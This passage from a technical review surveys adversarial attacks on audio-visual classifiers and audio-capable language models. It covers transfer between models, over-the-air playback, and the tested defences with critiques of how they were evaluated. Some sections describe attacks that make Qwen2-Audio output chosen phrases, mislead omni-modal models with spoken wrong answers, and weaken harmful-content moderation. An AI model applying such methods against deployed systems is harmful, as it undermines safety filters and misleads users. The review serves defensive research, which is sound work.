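The temporal attack beat the best earlier method tested by 15.7%, and the combined attack succeeded 95.2% of the time across the eight models. That average includes the source model, but even if the attack always succeeded there, the other seven would average 94.5%. On MIT-MUSIC, the combined attack succeeded 97.1% of the time, compared with 85.1% for the best earlier method.

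More steps didn't reliably help attacks transfer, and repeated FGSM transferred worse as the number of steps grew, probably because its perturbations fit the source model closely, as described earlier. Using several source models helped far more. When Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations on seven models at once and tested them on the eighth, both new attacks succeeded every time, whichever model they held out.

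These conditions strongly favour the attacker. All the models were trained on the same clips, and each encoder was used in half of the models. On MIT-MUSIC, attacks transferred more easily between models with similar designs, such as two that differed only in how they combined the features. A real attacker would rarely have seven models so similar to the target.

One test used VideoLLaMA2, a target much less similar to the classifiers on which the researchers computed the perturbations. They gave it the altered clips and asked which object was making the sound. It answered wrongly on 74 of 100 clips from the combined attack and 41 of 100 from the best earlier method. In one case it mistook an aeroplane for car racing. The researchers don't report how many unaltered clips it got wrong, so some of the 74 errors might have occurred without the attack. Still, the gap between 74 and 41 is hard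 to explain unless the perturbations also affected VideoLLaMA2.

All of these attacks altered both streams. They show that audio-visual perturbations can transfer, not that they would transfer with one stream left clean.

### Where transfer nearly failed

In contrast, attacks made on two modified versions of TalkNet, the active speaker detector, barely affected the original, although those versions shared most of its design. Chen and colleagues called the transferred attacks "almost ineffective". These attacks also altered both sound and image, so an unaltered stream can't explain why they failed.

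In the *SoundBreak* preprint, attacks also seem to transfer poorly between omni-modal models. The table gives the share of correct answers made wrong by a sound-only perturbation that was optimized to make the right answer less likely.

| Model attacked | Perturbation from VideoLLaMA2 (%) | Perturbation from Qwen 2.5 Omni (%) | Perturbation from Qwen 3 Omni (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 Omni | 3.62 | 1.12 | 4.40 |
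| Qwen 2.5 Omni | 4.61 | 5.10 | 3.80 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 10.27 | 1.97 | 1.80 |

Hussain and colleagues conclude that the attacks exploit features particular to each model. They may be right, but this table is weak evidence for it, because the perturbation trained on VideoLLaMA2 hardly worked even on that model. Its success rate on Qwen 2.5 Omni was 45% of its rate on VideoLLaMA2, and on Qwen 3 Omni it was 35%. The FGSM attack on event classifiers kept a similar share, 40%. The perturbation was also so loud that any noise at that volume might have flipped a few per cent of answers.

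For the much stronger encoder attack, the preprint reports transfer only as a change in the encoders' features, not as the number of Qwen answers flipped. Its table and text are inconsistent about which figure belongs to which pair of encoders. On either reading, the similarity between Qwen 2.5 Omni's attacked and clean features was 0.75 or 0.77 under the attack made for VideoLLaMA2, and 0.74 under the attack made for Qwen 2.5 Omni itself. The two attacks therefore disturbed Qwen's encoder about equally. Either the encoder attack transfers better than the conclusion suggests, or both figures mostly reflect loud noise.

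### What could reconcile these results

Whether an attack works without access to the model probably depends most on whether the attacker has a model with a common ancestor. Many organisations take a public speech recogniser, train it further on their own recordings and keep the result private. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) attacked such private models using only the public originals. Across four recognisers and three languages (Polish, Portuguese and Arabic), the attack raised the average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. It could change each sample of the recording by at most about 4.5% of the speech's typical amplitude. The models remained vulnerable after as much as 1,000 hours of further training.

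Sharing a model's design but not its parameters helps an attacker much less. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) cites an experiment on DeepSpeech2 in which targeted attacks failed to transfer even between copies that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. This result isn't directly comparable with that of Nafez and colleagues, who counted any error, because a targeted attack has to produce one exact sentence. Still, a model fine-tuned from a public one starts from parameters the attacker can download, unlike a copy retrained from scratch.

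Attacks may also transfer less well between speech recognisers than between image classifiers. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) attributes the difference to speech recognisers being more complex and varied, which makes an attacker's substitute model less similar to the target. This is consistent with the finding by Olivier and colleagues, described earlier, that attacks transfer readily among pretrained recognisers, since similar pretraining gives models similar features.

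The strength of the attack is the other likely factor. In the TalkNet experiments, even the joint attack with full access left the detector well above chance. If a perturbation barely works on the model it was made for, a small loss of effect is enough to make it fail on another. Chen and colleagues also used ordinary iterative attacks, without the additions that Zhang, Liang and colleagues made to improve transfer.

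For omni-modal models, an attacker may not need transfer. The spoken wrong answers described earlier require no gradients and misled even Gemini 3.7 Flash. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the attack worked with different speech synthesisers, with success rates between 29% and 39% on questions about sounds. In a content-moderation test, Chen and Ghadiyaram added speech describing harmful videos as safe, and detection of harmful content fell by about 18%. But they mixed the speech into the file rather than playing it in a room.

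### What a room does to a perturbation

When a loudspeaker plays a click, a microphone across the room picks up the click and then its echoes from the walls, floor and furniture. This record is the room impulse response. Any other sound can be treated as a long series of clicks of different sizes, so the microphone receives

$$y_t=\sum_k h_k\,x_{t-k},$$

where $x$ is the sound played and $h_k$ is the strength of the echo that arrives $k$ samples late. The operation is called convolution, written $h*x$.

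Suppose a room produces a single echo, which arrives one sample after the direct sound and is 80% as strong. A perturbation of (1, −1, 1, −1) reaches the microphone as (1, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.8), because the echo cancels most of the middle. A slower pattern, (1, 1, 1, 1), arrives stronger, as (1, 1.8, 1.8, 1.8, 0.8). Real rooms have thousands of echoes, which weaken some frequencies and strengthen others depending on the positions of the loudspeaker, the microphone and the objects in the room. At 16,000 samples a second, sound travels about two centimetres between samples, so moving a phone slightly can change how a finely tuned perturbation combines with its echoes.

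The equipment changes the sound too. A small loudspeaker reproduces deep notes poorly, and a microphone picks up some frequencies better than others. Compression then discards details that people are unlikely to hear, which is where an attacker trying to go unnoticed tends to hide the perturbation.

If someone is speaking while the attacker's loudspeaker plays, there are two impulse responses, because the voice and the perturbation start from different places. The microphone receives

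$$h_s*x_a+h_p*\delta_a+n,$$

where $h_s$ is the response from the speaker's position, $h_p$ the response from the loudspeaker's, and $n$ the background noise. An attacker who doesn't know the room can simulate many rooms and look for one perturbation that does damage on average. It can't be tuned to any particular room, so it will usually have to be louder.

Carlini and Wagner's 2018 attack did not account for the effects of playback and recording, and it stopped working when played aloud. Later that year, Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, included those effects in their search for adversarial audio, and their attack on a speech recogniser still worked when played aloud.

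Simulation can also change how dangerous an attack appears. In *Room for Error*, Cullen, Marchant and colleagues (2026) ran more than eight million simulated tests on Whisper and wav2vec and found that taking acoustics into account increased word error rates by up to 94.5% in relative terms, so an error rate of 20% could become about 39%. They also argue for measuring loudness both near the people in the room, because it affects how noticeable an attack is, and at the microphone, because it affects how well the attack works. With few echoes, a loudspeaker half a metre from a phone and two metres from its owner is about 12 dB quieter where the owner is than at the phone.

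Hussain and colleagues added simulated room responses to the published version of *SoundBreak*, and the abstract reports that their sound-only attacks "remain effective". It gives no success rate for this test to compare with the 96% reported for digital attacks. Room responses also don't account for the other obstacles listed in the preprint, which were background noise, the frequency response of loudspeakers and microphones, and lossy compression. Anyone in the room would also hear the strongest perturbation, which was louder than the original sound.

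### Attacks played aloud

The clearest recent evidence comes from a language model that takes sound but no images. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026) tried to make Qwen2-Audio output a chosen phrase by playing sounds through a laptop's speaker and recording them on a phone. An attack optimised only for digital input never worked, but one designed to withstand shifts in timing, background noise and lost frequencies worked every time, even when the model was told to ignore background noise.

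That 100% comes from a narrow test in which the researchers had full access to the model and used one loudspeaker and one phone. They varied the random seed of the model's reply but not the room. The recorded attack failed after every change they made to the sampling rate, and after compression with a neural network at every setting they tried. The original digital file survived small changes to the sampling rate, so playing it through the air had removed most of its tolerance for them. Sadasivan and colleagues expect that an attacker who knew about the compression could prepare for it too.

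Attacks that change the voice itself may survive being played through the air better. Liao and colleagues played recordings altered by their feature attack through a loudspeaker and captured them on smartphones facing it. The speech recogniser got 78.23% of words wrong, compared with 7.45% for clean recordings played the same way, so the loudspeaker and the room caused few errors by themselves. The attack had caused about as many errors in Whisper-small without playback. Its changes are part of the synthesised voice, so they depend less on faint detail that a room could destroy.

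Speaker verification has also failed in a real room. *Attack on practical speaker verification system using universal adversarial perturbations* (2021) describes a test with a live volunteer in a meeting room of about 7.6 by 8.8 metres, using impulse responses measured there. Every attempt to pass as someone of the same gender succeeded. Because the attacker spoke live, the attack also got past a detector of replayed recordings 67.7% of the time, compared with 37.7% for earlier attacks that came entirely from a loudspeaker.

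### Reaching the microphone or the camera

To attack the sound physically, an attacker needs a loudspeaker within range. It doesn't have to be in view, and one loudspeaker can reach every device in the room, but the sound also reaches everyone there. To attack the images, the attacker has to put something in the camera's view, such as a printed patch, a camouflage pattern, a screen or a projected light. It works only while it is in the frame, where a person may notice it.

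Altered images seem to survive being captured by a camera more easily than altered sounds survive being played through the air. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) found that many altered pictures still fooled an image classifier when seen through a phone's camera, although the attack made no allowance for the camera. Carlini and Wagner's altered sounds, published two years later, failed when played through the air. But photographing a picture that is already altered is an easy case, because an attacker outside the camera can't adjust every pixel of a live scene and usually controls only the part that a patch or light covers.

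An attacker with only a loudspeaker can sometimes corrupt the images as well as the sound. *Giving AI a Headache* (2026) describes earlier research in which sound at the resonant frequency of a camera's stabiliser made the stabiliser compensate for movement that wasn't there. In nearly every case, the resulting blur stopped popular object detectors from classifying objects.

Someone who uploads a video needs none of this equipment because they can edit the file directly. The platform's compression is the main thing that might weaken the perturbation. Uploaders can normally edit both the sound and the images, so they don't have to limit their attack to one. The attackers who do are mostly those who have a loudspeaker but no access to the camera, or a patch but no access to the microphone. Researchers have tested these cases least.

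The nearest experiment to an over-the-air attack is a simulation. In *Sound Adversarial Audio-Visual Navigation*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2022) placed a robot with a camera and two microphones in digital scans of real buildings and had it search for a sound source. An attacker tried to distract the robot with a second source, changing its position, volume and type of sound at each step. The simulator used room impulse responses for both sources, kept the distraction quieter than the target and left the images unchanged. A robot trained without distractions performed badly when they were present, while one trained against the attacker did much better.

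This shows that misleading sound can make a system fail even when its images are clean, but the attacker used ordinary sounds, not computed perturbations. The task also makes the attack easier, because the camera can show the robot where the walls are but often not which object is making the noise. Clean frames would help a cello classifier far more.

The clean stream should help most against a weakened attack. In the earlier two-class example, a white-box attack that lowers the sound score by 5 defeats the combined model. If transfer between models or a room's echoes reduce that drop to 2, the clean video keeps the answer right. Researchers could test this by playing the same perturbation in the same room to a combined model, a sound-only model and a video-only model, with the camera filming the scene as usual.

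## Which defences have been tested, and how far do they hold?

Several defences restore much of the accuracy that an attack removes. But few researchers have tested them against attacks on sound or image alone, and in most of those tests the defended model still does worse than a model that ignores the attacked stream. Training on attacked clips has held up best when other researchers repeated the tests. A defence for active speaker detection has the highest scores, but little evidence supports them.

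Three groups tested their defences against attacks on a single input. Tian and Xu push the sound and image features apart and clean them with stored examples. Yang, Lin and colleagues train a network to spot the stream that doesn't fit. Yang, Wei and colleagues strengthen whichever stream the model has learned less well. Two other groups tested their defences only against attacks on both inputs at once. Li, Qu and colleagues blend training clips, and Chen and colleagues group the features more tightly. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, who penalise steep gradients, attacked the features inside the model rather than the raw inputs.

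The arrows in the table go from the ordinary model's score to the defended model's. The last column gives the score of a model without the attacked stream. On Kinetics-Sounds, that is the defended model with the stream removed, which is usually an easier baseline to beat than a separately trained model. Scores are mAP for AudioSet and active speaker detection and accuracy elsewhere, all in percent.

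| Defence | Data | Stream attacked | Attack and budget | Clean | Under attack | Without the attacked stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separated features, memory bank | MIT-MUSIC | Sound | FGSM, 0.06 | 88.5 → 90.4 | 51.9 → 73.1 | 81.7 |
| Separated features, memory bank | MIT-MUSIC | Sound | MIM, 0.06 | 88.5 → 90.4 | 20.2 → 64.4 | 81.7 |
| Separated features, memory bank | MIT-MUSIC | Images | MIM, 0.06 | 88.5 → 90.4 | 16.4 → 27.9 | 59.6 |
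| Odd-one-out network | EPIC-Kitchens | Sound | PGD, 0.8 | 30.2 → 31.4 | 0.0 → 22.1 | 25.6 |
| Odd-one-out network | EPIC-Kitchens | Frames | PGD, 8/256 | 30.2 → 31.4 | 0.0 → 16.8 | 21.9 |
| Adversarial training | Kinetics-Sounds | Sound | PGD, $\ell_2$ 1.0 | 64.3 → 65.6 | 11.0 → 36.9 | 26.2 |
| Balanced margins and adversarial training | Kinetics-Sounds | Sound | PGD, $\ell_2$ 1.0 | 64.3 → 76.2 | 11.0 → 46.4 | 62.6 |
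| Balanced margins and adversarial training | Kinetics-Sounds | Images | PGD, $\ell_2$ 1.0 | 64.3 → 76.2 | 61.6 → 69.8 | 54.7 |
| Blended clips | AudioSet | Both | PGD, $\ell_2$ 0.1 | 42.7 → 42.4 | 18.2 → 23.4 | – |
| Grouped features | Active speaker detection | Both | PGD, 0.0005 sound, 0.5 images | 92.6 → 91.8 | 47.8 → 93.2 | – |
| Gradient penalty | AVMNIST (digits) | Both | PGD on features, $\lambda$ 0.5 | 69.0 → 62.2 | 0.1 → 11.1 | – |

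The rows report tests that used different tasks and budgets, so they can't be used to rank the defences. None of the tests covers an audio-visual speech recogniser or an omni-modal model.

### Pushing the features apart

The first part of Tian and Xu's defence changes the training loss. It adds the cosine similarity between the sound features $f_a$ and the image features $f_v$ to the ordinary classification loss $L_{\text{CE}}$:

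$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\frac{f_a\cdot f_v}{\|f_a\|\,\|f_v\|}.$$

Training can lower this loss by making the two sets of features less alike, and over many clips it moves them into separate regions.

Tian and Xu push the sound and image features apart because they argue that making them match discards whatever only one stream contains, even when both describe the same event, such as a cello being played. Separating the streams also lets each one's features for a class form a tight cluster, so an attacker should have to move them further to reach another class. Under an FGSM attack on the sound in MIT-MUSIC, pushing the features apart gave 70.19% accuracy, while pulling them together gave 52.88%, barely above the undefended model's 51.92%.

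The second part is a memory bank, a matrix $M$ whose columns are the features of clean training clips. When a new clip arrives with features $f$, the system looks for a combination of a few stored clips that comes close to them:

$$\min_{\alpha}\;\|f-M\alpha\|_2^2+\lambda\|\alpha\|_1 .$$

The second term keeps most entries of $\alpha$ at zero. The cleaned features are $M\alpha$. If an attack adds something to a cello's features that no clean clip contains, no combination of stored clips can reproduce it, so the cleaned features leave it out.

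The bank would not remove a perturbation that makes the cello's features resemble a real guitar's. Tian and Xu found that averaging the cleaned and original features worked better than using the cleaned ones alone, but the average keeps half of whatever the attacker added. On its own, the bank raised accuracy by only two points under the attack on sound and five under the attack on images.

With both parts of the defence in place, the model classified 76 of the 104 MIT-MUSIC videos correctly under FGSM on the sound, compared with 54 before. An image-only model gets 85. The gain is larger under the stronger MIM attack, from 21 videos to 67, so the defence also helps against attacks that take more than one step. It helps much less when MIM attacks the images. The model then classified 29 videos correctly, compared with 17 before, while a sound-only model gets 62. On Kinetics-Sounds, the defended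 model scored 44.72% under MIM on the sound and 16.04% under MIM on the images, compared with clean baselines of 66.08% and 35.99%.

Tian and Xu used the same general-purpose attacks on the defended model as on the ordinary one. They describe no adaptive attack, such as one that searches for perturbations the bank would preserve.

### A defence that stops listening

A model can look robust to attacks on sound because it hardly uses sound. Tian and Xu noticed this when they tested a defence from image recognition, the prototype conformity loss, which pulls the features of each class towards a common centre. On MIT-MUSIC, the model trained with this loss scored 81.73% when FGSM was used to attack the sound, the same as the image-only model. An attack on the images cut its accuracy to 37.50%, and adding an attack on the sound lowered that by only one more point.

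On AVE, the third dataset, the same defence in effect turned the combined model into an image-only one. Under FGSM on the images, the defended model scored 17.91%, compared with 17.66% for the real image-only model. On clean clips it scored 61.94%, below the image-only model's 65.17%. Under the attack on sound it scored 61.69%, compared with 40.55% for the undefended model, so that result alone would make the defence look successful.

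Averaging over attacks doesn't solve the problem. On Kinetics-Sounds under FGSM, the image-only model averages 34.50% over the sound, image and joint attacks, well above the undefended combined model's 23.61%, because an attack on the sound can't touch it. Tian and Xu therefore proposed a measure that also counts clean accuracy, which they call relative improvement:

$$RI=(C_d+A_d)-(C_0+A_0).$$

Here $C$ is the accuracy on clean clips, $A$ is the average accuracy over the three attacks, $d$ marks the defended model and $0$ the undefended one. A model that stops using sound usually loses clean accuracy, which lowers its score. For the image-only model on MIT-MUSIC under FGSM, the result is (81.73 + 34.94) − (88.46 + 37.50) = −9.29.

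But the penalty for biased models is too small against a stronger attack. Under MIM, the undefended model's average drops from 37.50% to 12.18% while the image-only model's stays the same. The image-only model's relative improvement becomes +16.03, so discarding the sound counts as a good defence by this measure. On Kinetics-Sounds under MIM, the prototype loss even beats Tian and Xu's own method, by 19.44 to 15.45. They acknowledge that biased models need a heavier penalty.

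It seems safer to report the clean score and the score under each attack separately, beside both baselines. Testing the defended model without sound is also useful, because its scores will barely change if it ignores sound.

Tian and Xu's full defence passes part of this test. Its clean accuracy on MIT-MUSIC is nearly nine points above the image-only model's, so it clearly uses the sound. But the defence increased the number of correctly classified videos by 46 when MIM attacked the sound and by only 12 when MIM attacked the images. This difference would be expected if training had also made the model rely less on sound and more on images.

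### Finding the stream that doesn't fit

Yang, Lin and colleagues built the odd-one-out network described earlier, which compares the features of three streams and estimates which one, if any, an attacker has altered. Their defence uses those estimates to decide what to combine. For sound, frames and motion, the model has four small fusion networks. Three of them each leave out one stream, and the fourth uses everything. If $e_i$ is the output of fusion network $i$ and $o_i$ the estimated probability that goes with it, the combined features are

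$$z=\sum_{i=1}^{4} o_i\,e_i .$$

Suppose the network assigns a 70% probability to the sound being corrupt and 10% to each of the other three possibilities. The version without sound then supplies 70% of the combined features. The other 30% still lets in some of the attacked sound, so the defence blocks more of the attack when the network is more confident that the sound is corrupt.

The odd-one-out network and the fusion networks were trained on clean clips and on clips with each stream attacked in turn, while the encoders were left unchanged. The defence was then tested with ten-step PGD through the whole defended model. This test is more demanding than most in this field because the gradients pass through the odd-one-out network, so the attacker can learn to mislead it.

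An action in EPIC-Kitchens counts as correct only if the model gets both the verb and the noun right. Under attack, the undefended model's accuracy was 0%. The defended model scored 22.1% when the sound was attacked, compared with 25.6% for a model trained without sound, and 16.8% when the frames were attacked, compared with 21.9% for a model trained without frames. Accuracy on unattacked clips rose slightly, from 30.2% to 31.4%. The defence therefore recovers most of the accuracy available from the unattacked stream alone, but the model still does worse than one trained without the attacked stream.

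Training the fusion step on attacks doesn't by itself explain the gain. Yang, Lin and colleagues gave the same kind of training to two earlier fusion methods, one of which uses gates. Under the attack on sound, these identified only 8.0% and 7.0% of actions correctly. The defence also helped on film reviews, where it raised the score under an attack on sound from 56.9% to 73.2%. A model without sound scored 78.6%.

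The network identified only 66.8% of clean clips as clean, so it often steered the model away from a healthy stream. With three streams this apparently does little harm, since two remain. With only sound and images, a false alarm would discard half of the evidence, and there would be no third stream to check against when the two disagree.

Treating frames and motion as separate streams is also a problem, because software computes the motion from the frames, so someone who edits the video would usually disturb both. Two of the three streams would then be corrupt, and the clean sound might look like the odd one out. Yang, Lin and colleagues altered only one stream at a time and left attacks on several to future work. The attack on sound is therefore the most realistic of their kitchen tests.

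The defence should take little compute because it does not retrain the encoders. This holds for the driving system, where training on attacks updates about 3% of the parameters. In the kitchen model, however, the fusion part has 57.9 million parameters and the encoders have 30.8 million, so training on attacks still updates most of the model.

### Training on attacks or on blends

Adversarial training is the oldest of these defences and the simplest to describe. At each step, the trainer attacks the current model and then updates it to classify the attacked clips correctly:

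$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta_a,\,\delta_v} L\big(F_\theta(x_a+\delta_a,\;x_v+\delta_v),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and the inner search stays within the perturbation budgets. With ten-step PGD, every update needs ten extra gradient calculations, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computing. It can also lower accuracy on clean clips.

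Li, Qu and colleagues looked for a defence that needs less computation. Their method, a form of mixup, trains the model on blends of two clips from different classes. A blend might contain 70% of a siren clip and 30% of a dog clip, in both sound and video, and its label is 70% "siren" and 30% "dog". This should make the model's answer change gradually from one class to the other, leaving fewer sharp boundaries for an attacker to push a clip across. They blended only classes that did badly on the blending test described earlier and whose clips lay close together in feature space.

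On AudioSet, the ordinary model scored an mAP of 0.182 under the joint attack, compared with 0.199 for the adversarially trained model and 0.234 for the one trained on blends. On clean clips, blending lowered the score only from 0.427 to 0.424, while adversarial training lowered it to 0.397. On Kinetics-Sounds, blending raised accuracy under the joint attack from 5.0% to 15.2%. In that test, mAP rose while AUC, another ranking score, fell sharply, so one of those figures may be wrong.

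Li, Qu and colleagues ran single-stream attacks only on the ordinary model, so their results don't show what blending does when one stream is clean. Yang, Wei and colleagues later ran that test on their version of Kinetics-Sounds, and the defences ranked in the reverse order. With PGD on the sound alone, their ordinary model scored 11.0%, blending 14.7%, Tian and Xu's defence 31.4% and adversarial training 36.9%.

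Adversarial training also did best under joint attacks with half that budget. It scored 50.7% on Kinetics-Sounds, compared with 32.7% for blending and 26.8% with no defence. On VGGSound the figures were 40.9%, 13.5% and 5.6%. The reason it did so poorly on AudioSet is unclear. That dataset is far larger and its clips can have several labels, and the AudioSet model may not have trained on attacks for long enough or at the right strength.

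Some defences can make a model less robust on data their designers didn't use. Yang, Wei and colleagues also tested them on UCF101, a set of action videos with frames and motion but no sound. Under PGD, a multi-step attack, applied to both frames and motion, the undefended model scored 43.1%, Tian and Xu's defence 24.3% and blending 19.2%. Testing only with a one-step attack would have missed most of this harm, because the scores were then 50.6%, 48.3% and 41.3%, in the same order.

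Adversarial training makes a model more robust to attacks, but not to every kind of poor recording. When Yang, Wei and colleagues added random noise to both streams, the adversarially trained model scored 52.4% and the ordinary one 52.5%. Under the joint PGD attack, however, the adversarially trained model was nearly twice as accurate. Testing only with wind, blur or static would have missed this benefit, and testing only with attacks can miss a weakness to noise.

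### Strengthening the neglected stream

Yang, Wei and colleagues based their own defence on the formula described earlier, by which a model is more robust when each stream gives a large margin and a stream that is easy to perturb gets little weight. They call this two-step method certifiable robust multi-modal training.

The first step adds a penalty that falls fastest when the weaker stream improves. If each stream has only one rival class to beat, by margins $g_a$ and $g_v$, the penalty for a clip is

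$$\ln\big(e^{-g_a}+e^{-g_v}\big).$$

If the sound margin is 3 and the image margin is 0.5, the penalty is −0.42. Raising the sound margin by 1 lowers the penalty by only 0.05, while raising the image margin by 1 lowers it by 0.88, so training focuses mostly on the image margin. The second step keeps the encoders fixed and adjusts only the weight on each stream to raise the guaranteed limit on the perturbation.

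Under a PGD attack on the sound, this training alone raised accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds from 11.0% to 32.7%, slightly less than adversarial training did. Combining the two gave 46.4%. Clean accuracy also rose from 64.3% to 76.2%, which is unusual for a defence and suggests that the ordinary model used its images poorly.

The defences made the image half of the model much better. Without sound, the ordinary model scored 23.0% and the model with both defences scored 62.6%. However, the defended model scored 16 points lower with attacked sound than with no sound, so the defences did not stop the attacked sound from reducing its accuracy. Under the attack on the images, it scored 69.8%, compared with 54.7% without images, but this perturbation was so small that even the ordinary model lost less than three points.

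The same distinction is clearer in the results for gradient blending, which also trains the streams more evenly but wasn't designed to resist attacks. With the sound missing, it raised accuracy from 23.0% to 43.0%, but with the sound under attack, accuracy rose only from 11.0% to 15.7%. A good second stream evidently helps little if the first can still override it.

The guarantee in the method's name doesn't apply to these scores, which come from testing the models against particular attacks. The method also did little for a transformer trained from scratch on VGGSound. Accuracy rose from 22.8% to 23.7% under PGD on the sound and fell from 43.1% to 42.8% under PGD on the images. Yang, Wei and colleagues used only the method's first step in this test, because each stream in a transformer affects the other's features and the formula no longer applies.

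### A retest with a stronger attack

Zhang, Liang and colleagues retested several of these defences against their combined attack on both streams. They trained eight event classifiers with each defence and gave the attacker full access. The methods that included adversarial training outperformed Tian and Xu's defence and blending by 10.9 points. They list the odd-one-out network among the earlier defences but left it out of their comparison.

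They chart attack success rates but give no table of accuracies, so the gap shows which defences did better but not whether any of them left a usable classifier. The gap agrees with the single-stream results from Yang, Wei and colleagues, and together the two tests support adversarial training more strongly than either does alone.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues also designed a form of adversarial training for video that takes less computation. It cuts a clip into segments, computes one perturbation from a sample of the frames in each segment, and applies it to the whole segment. If it samples two frames in ten, the attack processes only a fifth of the clip. Each training cycle goes from easy to hard. The attack gradually uses more of the clip and more steps, and the method switches off a growing share of the fusion layer, so that the model doesn't adapt to one kind of attack.

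In tests by Zhang, Liang and colleagues on one classifier, masking a fixed 20% of both the frames and the model's parameters stopped 3.8% more attacks than plain adversarial training did. Varying the masked share in a smooth cycle added another 1.4%. Their method beat the combined defence from Yang, Wei and colleagues by 2.28% on Kinetics-Sounds and 2.2% on MIT-MUSIC. That lead is small, and part of it may come from training the models against the same attack used in the test.

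### The 93% result

Chen and colleagues report a far better result for TalkNet, the active speaker detector. A joint PGD attack cut its mAP to 47.79%. Adversarial training raised this to between 54% and 60%, depending on the attack used in training. Adding two terms to the loss instead, without training on attacked clips, raised it to 93.15%.

One term makes the average features of speaking and silent frames less similar, separately for sound and for images. The other brings the sound and image features of the same frame closer together. This second term does the opposite of Tian and Xu's rule, yet both groups explain their results by saying that it is hard to push features out of a tight cluster.

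Both could be right about their own tasks. A speaker detector judges whether a voice belongs to a face, so comparable audio and visual features may help it, while an event classifier benefits from information found in only one stream. But the shared explanation is weak because it supports opposite methods, and the result needs closer checking before anyone relies on it.

The score is higher than the model's 91.81% on ordinary clean clips because the attack test used only clips that every compared model classified correctly, so each model began at 100%. The attack was also tiny. Volunteers could hardly tell the altered clips from the originals, so pixel values probably run from 0 to 255, which would make the budget of 0.5 half of one brightness level. An ordinary video file stores only whole levels and couldn't record such a small change accurately. By comparison, Tian and Xu's budget of 0.06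 is about 15 levels.

The results for other combinations of terms are erratic. Chen and colleagues tried four terms, and each helped when used alone. Pulling every frame's features towards the centre of its class gave 88.93%, and separating the class centres gave 80.98%, but the two together gave only 64.11%. Another pair gave 49.27%, almost no better than no defence. If the protection came from tighter clusters, adding a second term that also tightens or separates them shouldn't undo so much of the gain. Luck in training or a flaw in the attack might explain some of it.

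### When the gradient gives no direction

PGD finds a harmful perturbation by following the slope of the loss. A defence can defeat PGD by removing the slope without removing the harmful perturbation, a failure that researchers call masked gradients. For example, suppose an input is a single number, which the attacker may change by up to 0.5. The loss is 0.01 for any change below 0.4 and jumps to 3 beyond that. The slope at the starting point is zero, so PGD doesn't move, and the model seems robust. But an attacker who tries a change of 0.45 succeeds.

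Simple checks can show whether an attack was too weak to test a defence. An attack with many steps should do at least as much damage as one with a single step. An attacker with the model's gradients should do at least as well as one who uses a perturbation made for another model. With no limit on the size of the perturbation, an attack should always succeed, because it can replace the clip altogether. Random perturbations within the limit shouldn't cause errors that PGD misses. If a defended model fails any of these checks, its robustness score mainly reflects a poor attack.

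Tian and Xu's defence passes the first of these tests, since MIM did more damage than FGSM in every comparison on MIT-MUSIC. Chen and colleagues used three attacks on their defended models, but all three take many small steps along the same kind of gradient, so the close agreement between the results is little reassurance. Chen and colleagues tried perturbations from other models only on the original TalkNet, not on the defended models.

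Chen and colleagues' attacks raised only the classification losses. An adaptive attack would also target the features that their defence's new terms rearrange. For a speaking frame, it could push the features directly towards the average for silent frames, even where the final output gives no useful gradient. When they added adversarial training to their best pair of terms, the score under PGD reached 99.97%. The defence may be excellent, but the score would also be this high if PGD had failed to find damaging inputs that exist.

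Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (AAAI 2026) directly demonstrate how such a score can mislead, and also propose a defence. They add a penalty to fast forms of adversarial training that use one-step attacks. The penalty is the size of the loss gradient for each stream, so training works hardest on the stream with the steepest gradient. On CMU-MOSEI, the sentiment dataset with video, speech and text, the penalty raised the share of clips that stayed correct under PGD from 55.76% to 68.49% with the simplest form of training. On AVMNIST, which pairs images of digits with spoken ones, the best share was only 11.08%, and clean accuracy was about seven points lower than the undefended model's.

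They also tried penalising the gradient multiplied by the size of the features, their full measure of vulnerability. This seemed to work even better. On CMU-MOSEI, models trained in four different ways still got 73% to 76% of clips right under attack, almost as many as without an attack. But a model can lower this penalty by shrinking its features, and because the attacker's limit was set as a fraction of feature size, smaller features also meant the attacker could make only smaller changes.

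Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then attacked the inputs instead of the features. The models with the combined penalty were right on between 2.76% and 29.51% of clips. The models with the gradient penalty alone did better. Three were right on between 39.33% and 53.67%, and the fourth on 9.58%, down from 68.49% when the attack was on its features. Some of the input perturbations went beyond the values that real inputs can take, so the test was harsher than a real attack would be.
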